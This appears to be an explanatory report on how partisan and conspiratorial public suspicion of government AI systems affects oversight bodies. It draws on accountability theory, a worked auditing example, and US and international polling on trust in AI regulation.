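# Partisan and Conspiratorial Reactions to AI in Government, and Their Effect on Oversight

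## Automated government, its overseers, and two views of public suspicion

Algorithmic government is the use of software by public bodies to make or guide decisions about people. The software may be a program that compares two databases and flags mismatches, a statistical model that ranks unemployed people by their chances of finding work, or a chatbot that drafts replies to benefits claims. Governments adopt these systems mostly to save money and staff time, and sometimes because they hope a computer will treat people more evenly than officials do. Many citizens are wary of them. Some of this wariness comes from documented failures, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. Some comes from party loyalty, and some from a belief that officials are hiding a plot. Backlash is organised or widespread public opposition to a government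 system, whatever the reason for it.

Democracies rely on legislatures, auditors, courts, regulators and local councils to check on government. Scholars disagree about whether a suspicious public makes these bodies work better or worse, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use "suspicion" to mean different things.

### From data matching to generative AI

*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes algorithmic government, which covers automated decision-making and other uses of AI, from ordinary e-government. Putting a business registration form online is e-government because it makes registering quicker without changing how the government decides. Simple data matching also counts as algorithmic government when a payment or penalty follows from the match. An assessment cited in the paper found that 45% of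 US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies had experimented with AI or machine learning by 2020.

Two of their examples date from that same year. In the United Kingdom, after the pandemic disrupted school exams, the authorities assigned grades partly with an algorithm that used each school's past performance, which drew charges of bias. In Austria, the state employment agency planned to sort job-seekers by their predicted chance of finding work. The model gave lower scores to women and people with disabilities, and the data protection authority declared the system illegal.

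Generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which also carries out tasks, extend the range of work that governments can automate. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes an assistant that could interpret what a person types about their housing situation, retrieve the relevant records, and fill in and submit the subsidy application. The paper gives three reasons why a government that hands work to such a system may lose control of it. Officials may be unable to work out how the system reached a result (assessability), an agency may be unable to return to its old way of working once it has let its experienced staff go (dependency), and the person affected may find no clear way to challenge the decision (contestability). All three problems can arise without bad intent. A simple matching rule does better on assessability,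 since an auditor can read it line by line, but it can do just as badly on the other two.

### Who must explain, and to whom

Oversight is the power of bodies such as legislatures, auditors, courts, regulators and local councils to demand explanations from government, judge them and impose consequences. This definition follows the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens's much-cited *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor (an official or agency) and a forum (whoever is entitled to an answer). The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and give reasons for it. The forum can then ask questions, test the answers and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the Austrian case, the employment agency was the actor, the data protection authority was the forum, and the ruling of illegality was the judgement.

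Bovens insists on the last step, the possibility of consequences, which separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences need not actually be imposed. They can be formal, such as fines or disciplinary measures, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. On this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. An agency that publishes the code of its fraud-scoring model has done something useful, but nobody has yet questioned the agency, and nobody in particular has to judge it.

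He sorts the forums by type:

- Political forums are elected representatives and voters, with parties and the media in an informal role. Local councils belong here.
- Legal forums are the courts, which apply the most detailed standards.
- Administrative forums include audit offices, ombudsmen (officials who investigate citizens' complaints), inspectors general and independent supervisory authorities.
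- Professional bodies hold doctors, engineers and police officers to codes of practice.
- Interest groups, charities and associations of clients also ask for explanations, though Bovens doubts that they are full forums, because they often cannot judge or sanction anyone.

Different forums apply different criteria, so a system can satisfy an auditor who asks about value for money and then fail in court. Forums, in turn, face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders struggle to find the one who should answer for it. Software involves still more people, and the minister who ordered the system, the contractor who built it, the office that supplied the data and the caseworker who accepted its output can each blame another.

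Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose a failure and recommend a remedy, but they usually cannot enforce it, so Parliament has to put pressure on the minister. This matters for public suspicion because the bodies best equipped to examine an algorithm depend on party politicians to act on what they find. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) notes that scholars list partisan motives among the reasons the US Congress investigates the executive, alongside institutional, individual and policy ones. Still, it finds that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for it.

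### Police patrols and fire alarms

No overseer can examine everything. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems by routinely sampling agencies' work at its own expense, as an audit office would if it tested twenty randomly chosen government algorithms a year. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up procedures that let citizens, journalists and interest groups complain about an agency, and they intervene when someone complains.

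Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) explains why this arrangement can be sensible. The people a policy affects already know a good deal about it, so the legislature can learn from their complaints with almost no effort. Officials who expect complaints may also behave better. But the arrangement works only if somebody notices the harm, knows where it came from and has a reason to report it, and algorithmic government makes each of these conditions harder to meet. A person whose application fails may never learn that a score played any part. A person whom a faulty system overpays has little reason to write to the ombudsman. Cameron and Gordon draw on the economist Canice Prendergast for the general point that clients complain about wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants, much as students dispute marks that are too low but not marks that are too high. An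 overseer who relies only on complaints will therefore miss wrongful grants.

### Mistrust, distrust and conspiracy theories

Political science has an established distinction between mistrust of government, which is watchful doubt that changes with the evidence, and distrust, which is a settled expectation of bad faith that evidence does little to change. *How trust, mistrust and distrust shape the governance of the COVID-19 crisis* builds on this distinction to argue that policymakers might gain more from a mistrusting, information-seeking public than from a trusting one.

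Ordinary people seem able to use the distinction between mistrust and distrust. *Trust, Mistrust and Distrust* (2021) reports on ten focus groups with 75 people in England, who were introduced to three characters. Alex thinks the government will generally act in Alex's interests. Chris thinks it may not, and adjusts that view according to information and context. Charlie thinks it will not, and that it puts itself or others first. Participants then matched survey statements to the characters. The preprint *Beyond Trust*, which covers 13 surveys in 11 countries, finds that the three attitudes are distinct among the public and that trust is a minority position in every country studied. However, between 20% and 40% of people showed no coherent attitude, and earlier work had found that some of the survey questions captured both mistrust and distrust. The categories are still useful for analysis,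 but polls that report "low trust" have rarely separated mistrust from distrust.

Distrust can also be correct, as when an agency is acting against a group of people. Their settled suspicion may then help them organise and press for change. The difference between mistrust and distrust is how a belief responds to new information.

A conspiracy theory is a belief that a secret plot by powerful people explains events, held without adequate evidence or against it. Conspiracy mentality is a person's general readiness to explain events that way. Officials do sometimes conceal things, so alleging secrecy is not enough to make a claim a conspiracy theory. Accusing a minister of hiding a system's error rate is an ordinary accusation if the accuser has the internal memo, but it becomes a conspiracy theory if the accuser has no memo and treats its absence as proof of how well the minister hid it. Partisan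 suspicion doesn't require a plot, since a voter may object to a system simply because the other party runs it.

### Suspicion as the alarm

In *Counter-Democracy*, the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon makes an ambitious historical defence of public suspicion. He distinguishes legitimacy, which a government gains through the procedure of winning an election, from trust, the broader expectation that the winners will be honest and serve the common good, and will keep doing so. The two rarely coincide for long after an election. Democracies have therefore developed a second set of institutions and habits that organise distrust between elections, which Rosanvallon groups into powers of oversight, prevention and judgement. He calls them collectively "counter-democracy" and sees them as supporting elections rather than opposing them.

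Rosanvallon separates democratic distrust from an older, liberal suspicion of all state power, which he traces through Montesquieu, James Madison and Benjamin Constant, who thought liberty depended on the public's systematic opposition to the agents of government. Democratic distrust is meant to make elected officials keep their promises. He uses "distrust" and "mistrust" interchangeably, and much of what he praises is the watchful kind. His argument extends easily to technology, because he takes up the sociologist Ulrich Beck's observation that citizens cannot weigh technical risks without specialists and so must make the specialists explain themselves. People who have just lost a benefit cannot audit a scoring model themselves, but they can complain loudly enough that someone with the skill and legal power has to do it.

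The political scientist Pippa Norris offers survey evidence for a milder version of this view. In *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), she argues that trust is good only where it has been earned, and that cynics, who underrate a government's performance, and the credulous, who overrate it, are both mistaken. She advises people to trust but verify. Using surveys of more than 650,000 people in over 100 societies, she finds that trust in government rises with objective measures of its quality in countries with free information, but not in closed societies. If she is right, citizens of open societies are, on average, tolerable judges of their governments, and their doubts are some evidence of poor performance.

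Norris's evidence is correlational and concerns governments as a whole. In her account, citizens judge accurately because they learn what their government is doing from journalists and public records. That condition may not hold for software, since an opaque scoring system can leave citizens of a very open country about as ill-informed about it as citizens of a closed one. A defender of suspicion can fairly answer that this is a reason to demand more information, and that only suspicious people will bother to demand it.

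Even party rivalry can help, at least in theory. Cameron and Gordon model an official who is either skilled, and always picks the right policy, or unskilled, and picks it with probability q, somewhere between one half and one. Voters start out believing that the official is skilled with probability α. If they see neither the policy nor its results, they learn nothing. If they learn that the policy was wrong, they know the official is unskilled. If they learn that it was right, their estimate rises to α / (α + (1 − α)q), so with α at 0.5 and q at 0.6 it goes from 50% to 62.5%. An electoral challenger gains from any mistake by the incumbent and so will report it, whichever policy it involves. If the incumbent did well, the challenger keeps quiet, and voters can learn from that silence too. Cameron and Gordon conclude that challengers can be extremely informative, especially alongside what incumbents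 disclose, provided that voters can check the information with almost no effort or expense.

### Suspicion as the flood

Critics of public suspicion think this proviso is usually not met. The political theorists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum made the best-known recent version of this argument in their 2019 book *A Lot of People Are Saying*. They describe a style of accusation that relies on repetition, without evidence or even a theory. They argue that it strips legitimacy from political parties and from the institutions that produce knowledge, which include audit offices, without putting anything in their place.

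Cameron and Gordon divide those who raise alarms into three groups: neutral conduits, who report whatever they know; challengers; and interested parties, who want the same outcome whatever the facts. A concrete manufacturer, for example, will always report that the nation's bridges are crumbling. A listener learns nothing from a report that would be the same whatever the facts, so a sensible listener disregards it unless it comes with proof. Cameron and Gordon also describe a model of American courts by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec, in which a judge on a three-member panel can dissent to alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have strayed from its doctrine. A judge with extreme views dissents too often, over deviations that the Supreme Court would rather let pass. The Court may eventually start ignoring that judge's dissents and so miss the serious cases too.

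Partisans and conspiracy theorists harm oversight because they use the same hotlines, hearings and newspapers as people with well-founded complaints. A woman whose debt was wrongly calculated must then complain to an office that has come to expect baseless claims. Officials can also dismiss her more easily. Cameron and Gordon warn that when voters cannot check a challenger's charge for themselves, its target can dismiss it as "fake" or "phony". An inquiry that clears a system, meanwhile, doesn't reassure people who distrust the inquiry. They file the same complaint again, perhaps accusing the auditor too.

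Rosanvallon partly agrees. A chapter of *Counter-Democracy* (2008) treats populism as a pathology of both elections and counter-democracy, a politics that imagines a single united people and rejects foreigners, oligarchs and elites as hostile to it. Populists can easily place judges and auditors among those elites. He and the pessimists disagree mainly about how often public vigilance goes wrong and whether overseers can tell when it has. Models of judges and voters cannot answer these questions for benefit systems or police cameras, but they do show what to look for.

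### The arithmetic of alarms

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of suspicion. Suppose a country has 100 algorithmic systems, 10 of them faulty. Party A and Party B each run 50 systems, including 5 faulty ones. The national auditor can inspect 20 systems a year. Without complaints to guide the choice, the auditor picks 20 at random and expects to find 2 faulty systems.

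Now suppose that citizens complain only when they have evidence, such as a letter with the wrong sum in it. They raise alarms about 8 of the 10 faulty systems and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 sound ones. Of these 17 alarms, 8 (47%) are correct. The auditor can inspect all 17 systems and have three visits left.

Supporters of Party A, by contrast, object to all 50 of Party B's systems because Party B runs them. Five of those systems are faulty, or 10%, the same share as in the country as a whole. An auditor who inspects 20 of these systems can expect to find 2 faulty ones, the same as by picking 20 at random.

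| What guides the auditor | Faulty systems flagged | Sound systems flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Faults found in 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | – | – | – | about 2 |
| Alarms tied to evidence | 8 | 9 | 47% | about 8 |
| Partisan objections to Party B's systems | 5 | 45 | 10% | about 2 |

Bayes' rule explains the gap. Before any alarm, the odds that a given system is faulty are 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies those odds by the rate at which it goes off for faulty systems divided by the rate for sound ones. For alarms tied to evidence, the rates are 8 in 10 and 9 in 90, or 0.8 and 0.1, so the odds rise eightfold, to 8 to 9. For the partisan objections, the rates are 5 in 10 and 45 in 90, which are both 0.5, so the odds don't change. If Party B's supporters retaliate by objecting to all of Party A's systems, every system in the country will have drawn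 objections, but they still won't help the auditor tell faulty systems from sound ones.

The partisan objections are useless but harmless as long as the auditor can tell them from the alarms tied to evidence. They do damage when the auditor can't. Of the 17 alarms tied to evidence and 50 partisan objections, 13 are right, so an auditor who picks 20 of the 67 at random can expect fewer than four to be right. With the evidence-based alarms alone, the same 20 inspections would have found eight faults.

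This result depends on faults being split evenly between the parties. If Party B ran 8 of the 10 faulty systems, Party A's supporters would be right 16% of the time, and 20 inspections of their complaints would find about 3 faults. Partisan suspicion is informative only to the extent that party predicts failure. It also misses the faulty systems that Party A runs, because Party A's supporters never complain about them.

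### What indiscriminate suspicion can still do

There is a good reply to this. The example treats complaints only as pointers to particular systems, but complaints also create pressure. A minister who knows the opposition will attack every new system may decide it is easier to publish test results for all of them. Suppose Party B does so for its 50 systems, and outside experts reading the results do as well as the citizens with the wrong letters. They would flag 4 of the 5 faulty systems, along with 4 or 5 sound ones. The auditor could check those in about nine visits, spend the other eleven at random on Party A's systems, and find about 5 faults in the year instead of 2, even though the objectors knew nothing about any particular system.

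Publishing information may do some good even when hardly anyone reads it. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, who put their reports on individual schools online. He saw little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

The weak point of this reply is the minister's motive to publish. People whose distrust is settled will object as loudly to a tested system as to an untested one, so publishing will not win them over. The minister benefits from publishing only if people who can still change their minds are watching, such as undecided voters, a judge, or members of the minister's own party. If the indiscriminate objectors drown out everyone else, the minister can say that no disclosure would ever satisfy them and publish nothing. The reply is therefore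 strongest where a court or a statute can order publication, because the minister's opinion of the critics does not matter there.

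## Surveys in the United States: how party lines moved

In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the US government could regulate AI, but by early 2026 Democrats were more likely to doubt it. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, asked adults in both years how much confidence they had in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The 2026 figures come from a February survey of 5,119 people, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

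Republicans started 16 points more doubtful than Democrats and ended 13 points less doubtful, a swing of 29 points. Little of this shift is visible in the national figure, as doubt among all adults rose only from 62% to 67%. Fox News (2026) likewise found in a January poll that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, about the same share as in 2023.

The reversal was visible by late March 2025, two months after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, add that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, against a third of Republicans. Most Democrats, then, still thought a public authority could regulate AI but doubted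 their own government.

Researchers at Rutgers University found a similar reversal using a different question in their National AI Opinion Monitor, about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, a 23-point swing in the gap between the parties, while confidence among all adults stayed at about 46%. A total that low implies that people outside both parties, whom the partisan comparison leaves out, are less confident than either side.

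Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* is based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Respondents opted in instead of being drawn at random (a nonprobability sample), so the survey has no ordinary margin of error, although the researchers set quotas and reweighted the answers to match the population. YouGov (2026) offers a partial check. In its February poll, too, Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats did, but only a minority in each party trusted it. The Rutgers finding that Republicans are more trusting than Democrats therefore looks more reliable than the levels of trust it reports.

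Question wording also affects how far apart the parties appear. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, and 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time" (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The parties agree about AI's accuracy but differ on whether it will serve the public, which depends on the people who build and direct it.

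### Trust follows the White House

The leading explanation is the winner-loser gap, the difference in trust between supporters of the party in power and everyone else. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles polls since 1958 that ask Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. It reports that since the 1970s, members of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more. In May 2024, under Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government always or most of the time. In September 2025, under Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did.

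The gap between the parties' trust in the executive branch grew from an average of 26 points in the 1970s to 80 in the 2020s. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) traces most of this growth to opponents of the president's party, whose trust fell from 49% to 7%, while supporters' trust rose from 75% to 87%. In Gallup's September 2025 poll, 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted the executive branch.

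People may judge AI regulation by the party in charge of it. Rutgers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what random guessing would produce. Someone who can't assess an AI regulation can still form a view of the people in charge of it, and their party is the most visible thing about them.

Early in 2026, University of Pennsylvania pollsters asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on regulating AI, 73% of Democrats answered "better" and 68% of Republicans answered "worse". A question that names two politicians encourages partisan answers, but in both parties the answers on AI were the least partisan of the eight. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have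 done about the same on AI, compared with 10% on the economy.

The gap also swings on questions unrelated to AI. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 1,036 adults how much they trusted information from federal agencies. The table shows that result alongside the others.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Swing in the party gap |
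|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information, 2024 to 2026 (AP-NORC) | 72% to 41% | 26% to 49% | 54 points |
| Trust in the government in Washington, May 2024 to September 2025 (Bell) | 35% to 9% | 11% to 26% | 41 points |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, 2024 to 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% | 29 points |
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest, late 2024 to August 2026 (Rutgers) | 56% to 44% | 45% to 56% | 23 points |
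| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 to 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% | 13 points |

The gap between the parties swung further on questions that were closer to the federal government in general. This ranking is rough because the samples and answer scales differ, but the same people answered Pew's two questions, and the gap swung more than twice as far on government as on companies. One would expect this if most of the movement came from feelings about the government and only some from feelings about AI.

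Even among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, 61% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI in February 2026. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and Republicans were divided on the question. Confidence is low overall, and party affiliation raises or lowers it. In other countries, too, supporters of governing parties tend to trust their own state more with AI.

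Partisan differences in trust are smaller for state and local government than for the federal executive. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 68% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans trusted their state government, and 79% and 61% trusted their local government. Cities and states run many of the systems that affect people most directly, including police cameras and benefits software. On this evidence, residents' views of those systems should depend less on who is president. Gallup warns that its national averages combine Republican-led and Democratic-led states, so partisan differences within states probably cancel out. A Republican in California may distrust the state government much as a Democrat distrusts the Trump administration. Trust in Congress and the courts, which oversee the executive, also differs less by party than trust in the executive does.

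### Other explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is that people copy their party leaders' views of AI rather than react to who is in charge. Trump has embraced the technology, and his White House published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that recommended against regulating it. If Republicans were copying their leaders, they should have turned against regulation too. Within weeks of the plan, the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, briefing them on each proposal and showing them arguments for and against it before asking for their opinion. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its report on the survey, found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted AI that makes life-changing decisions to pass a government test before anyone used it.

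Many of those Republicans may never have heard of the plan, and people who have just read a balanced briefing are not typical voters. A later poll avoids the second problem. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models for government review voluntarily. The following week, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, they would support a formal review process, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Cues probably explain mood better than they explain views on policy. Pew found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%.

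The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president, and then to 51% in 2025. Most of that rise can't be a reaction to losing an election and looks like a reaction to AI instead.

Views of the AI companies may also have played a part. The Harris Poll ranks the reputations of 100 companies each year, and Axios reported that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its gap was 1 point. This suggests that partisan views of AI companies partly reflect which ones are close to the president, though one company is weak evidence. Pew's 13-point swing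 on companies is too small to account for the 29-point swing on government.

Axios also pointed to age, since younger voters lean left and worry more about losing entry-level jobs. Age may add to Democrats' doubts, but it cannot explain why Republicans grew more confident.

The remaining possible explanation is events. The most relevant is the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in January 2025, whose staff obtained access to personal records at several federal agencies. None of these pollsters asked about DOGE's use of data, but the timing of the fall in trust provides an indirect test. Democrats' trust in the government had already dropped from 35% to 15% by Pew's poll of 9 February 2025, when DOGE was three weeks old. It was also 15% in April 2017, early in Trump's first term, before DOGE existed. When Biden took over from Trump,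 the party gap in trust swung by 43 points between August 2020 and April 2021, about as far as it did after 2024.

The usual pattern doesn't explain the later fall in Democrats' trust from 15% to 9%, their lowest figure on record. In Trump's first term, their trust never went below 12% in Pew's polls. Nearly all of that drop came from liberal Democrats, whose trust fell from 14% to 5% between February and September 2025, while trust among moderate and conservative Democrats went only from 15% to 14%. DOGE could have contributed, as could the administration's other actions in those seven months.

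Democrats who want AI regulated have good reason to lose confidence in a government that has come out against regulating it, so their drop in confidence need not be partisan. But most Republicans also want AI strictly regulated, and their confidence rose. Unless those Republicans believe that Trump will regulate AI effectively despite his own plan, they are judging the government by its party.

### Where the parties agree

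In a Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans chose regulating AI strictly because of its risks over regulating it minimally to promote innovation. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats would let the government audit decision-making AI already in use and order repairs, and about three-quarters of each party would make companies disclose how they trained it. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was lightly regulated companies or strict rules letting China take the lead. A plurality in both parties, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, said light regulation was the bigger risk.

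Human review and disclosure are even more popular. Rutgers asked about hiring, lending, university admissions, parole and the order in which patients get medical procedures, and in each case fewer than one respondent in ten would let AI decide without human supervision. Some 76% want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 77% want schools to do so for students, and fewer than 6% disagree. Rutgers did not break these answers down by party in its summary, but the totals leave little room for a partisan split. If Republicans are about a third of adults, fewer than one Republican in five could oppose disclosure, even if every opponent were a Republican.

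The parties diverge again when pollsters ask about the government's record. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac's figures in March were 88% and 59%. These gaps of 22 and 29 points compare with a gap of 5 points on whether AI needs strict rules, and the difference probably reflects opinions of the president. The questions about rules are therefore a better guide for legislators who want to know what voters of both parties would accept.

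### Local officials divide over the rules

Local elected officials show a different pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. In 2022, 43% of Republican officials and 75% of Democratic officials thought the government should regulate AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 68% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats did.

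Hatz and colleagues found that party shaped officials' policy preferences more than their expectations of AI. Officials of both parties expected much the same effects, and 83% of the whole group expected more surveillance. Democrats were more supportive of audits of hiring systems, stricter requirements for AI in court decisions, and federal legislation on local governments' use of AI.

These surveys predate the change of president, so they can't show where local officials stand now. They do show how officials reacted to a shock from AI itself. Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulation rose in both parties, and the gap between them narrowed from 32 points to 16. After the 2024 election, ordinary voters' confidence in the government rose in one party and fell in the other, whereas a scare about the technology would have moved both parties the same way.

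Councils also have to question these systems, but 52% of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who feel poorly informed may rely on their party for the same reason voters do.

### Trust in the regulator and trust in the user

Pew's question is about the government regulating other people's AI. Someone can doubt that Congress will control the technology companies and still accept the tax office using software to find fraud. Another person may want strong regulation and object to any police use of AI. Answers about regulation are therefore weak evidence of what people think of the government's own use of algorithms.

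Few pollsters have asked about the government's own use of AI and reported the answers by party. The largest divisions are over the armed forces. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats supported the military's use of AI to select targets. For surveillance "for security purposes", the figures were 61% and 30%. Independents fell in between on both questions, at 36% and 44%. These gaps are about as wide as the one on the government's record, but they reflect more than one attitude. Republicans may back the armed forces under any president, and because Quinnipiac published no earlier figures for these questions, it is unclear whether the gaps opened in 2025 or were already there.

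In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on the effectiveness of government services over the next ten years. Among Republicans, 31% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one, compared with 18% and 37% among Democrats. Answers differed more by AI use than by party, with 36% of heavy users expecting a positive effect, compared with 12% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

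Even this question calls for a forecast about services in general, and people's answers change with the task. In a 2025 Pew survey, 70% of adults thought AI should help detect financial crimes, while 60% opposed giving it any role in decisions about how to govern the country, Axios reported. Only 26% would let AI assist with parole, the one decision on Rutgers' list that plainly belongs to the state, compared with 34% for hiring. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, also found voters sceptical of large federal contracts for AI. None of these three results is broken down by party, and no pollster cited here asked Republicans and Democrats separately about the systems that have caused the most trouble, such as software that flags benefit claimants for investigation.

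## Surveys across countries

American pollsters have rarely asked about the government's own use of AI. The best evidence comes from other countries, in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, has surveyed trust in public institutions every two years since 2021, and in 2025 it asked about AI in government for the first time. The survey covered 33 members, not including the United States, and five candidates for membership: Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania. The surveys in Brazil and Peru started earlier and did not ask about AI.

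Most respondents answered online between September and November 2025. Pollsters generally recruited them to fill quotas instead of drawing them at random, as the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) explains, so small differences between countries mean little.

### What people expect of their government's AI

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that agencies using AI would achieve each of six things. The OECD counts a rating of 6 or more as confident. On average, 43% were confident that agencies would tailor services better to individual needs, and 42% that they would reduce costs. Fewer were confident about safeguards: 37% that humans would keep oversight and the final say in critical areas, 35% that people would be treated fairly and without bias, 34% that the government would be open about where it uses AI, and 32% that agencies would protect personal information.

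The largest group, 35% of respondents, was not confident about any of the six items, while 22% were confident about five or six. But up to a quarter of people chose the midpoint or answered "don't know" on each item. Many respondents probably had no particular system in mind.

Doubt was more common among people who are more exposed to government decisions. Of those who felt financially insecure, 37% had no confidence on any item, as did 40% of those who felt they might face discrimination. The differences by age and education were larger. The share with no confidence on any item was 24% among people under 30, compared with 41% among those aged 50 and over, and 28% among the highly educated, compared with 42% among people with little formal education.

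More than 40% of people had low confidence in government AI in Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and Bulgaria. South Koreans and the Swiss were notably more positive. The share of people who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately ranged from 26% in Latvia to 60% in Switzerland, and the share who expected agencies to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes ranged from 29% in Peru to 79% in Finland.

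On the question about personal data, the average across member countries was 52%, 20 points higher than the share who expected agencies to protect personal information when using AI. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the AI question also mentioned unauthorised access, which includes access by hackers as well as officials.

People's views of the government as a regulator and as a user of AI are related. Respondents who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately expressed confidence in an average of 0.75 more of the six items than otherwise similar people. No other opinion about government had a stronger association with confidence, though the difference was modest.

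### Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about AI regulation, as part of the project that produced its March 2025 figures for the United States. Outside the United States it interviewed 28,333 adults, by telephone or face to face everywhere except Australia. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, followed by 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis. The median was 55%. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% distrusting it, and only five countries had a lower share who trusted theirs.

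Greece came last, with 22% of Greeks trusting their own country to regulate AI. More trusted the European Union (38%), the United States (37%) and even China (34%). In Nigeria, 46% trusted their own country, while 79% trusted the United States and the same share trusted China. People who answer this way doubt their own state in particular, rather than rejecting the technology or all authority.

In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos similarly asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that an average of 54% did, almost the same as Pew's median. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%. But the two polls' results often differ for individual countries.

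| Country | Trusts own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Trusts government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Japan | 41% | 32% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two sets of figures is only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Without India and Indonesia, which score high in both, the correlation is about zero.

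Recruitment probably explains part of this. Ipsos works mostly online, and online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many young, urban and educated people, a problem Stanford HAI notes in another survey. That would fit Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where Ipsos found more trust than Pew's face-to-face interviewers did. In Germany, Canada and Hungary, people may have been more polite about their country to a caller than on a web form. Survey mode cannot explain every difference, because Pew also found much more trust than Ipsos in Australia, where both worked online. A country's place in either ranking is therefore weak evidence about that country. Both pollsters found low trust in Japan and the United States, so that result is more reliable.

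### Governing parties and populist parties

In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues give the example of the 18-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. The winner-loser gap is therefore not unique to the United States, although American parties have since moved further apart on AI regulation.

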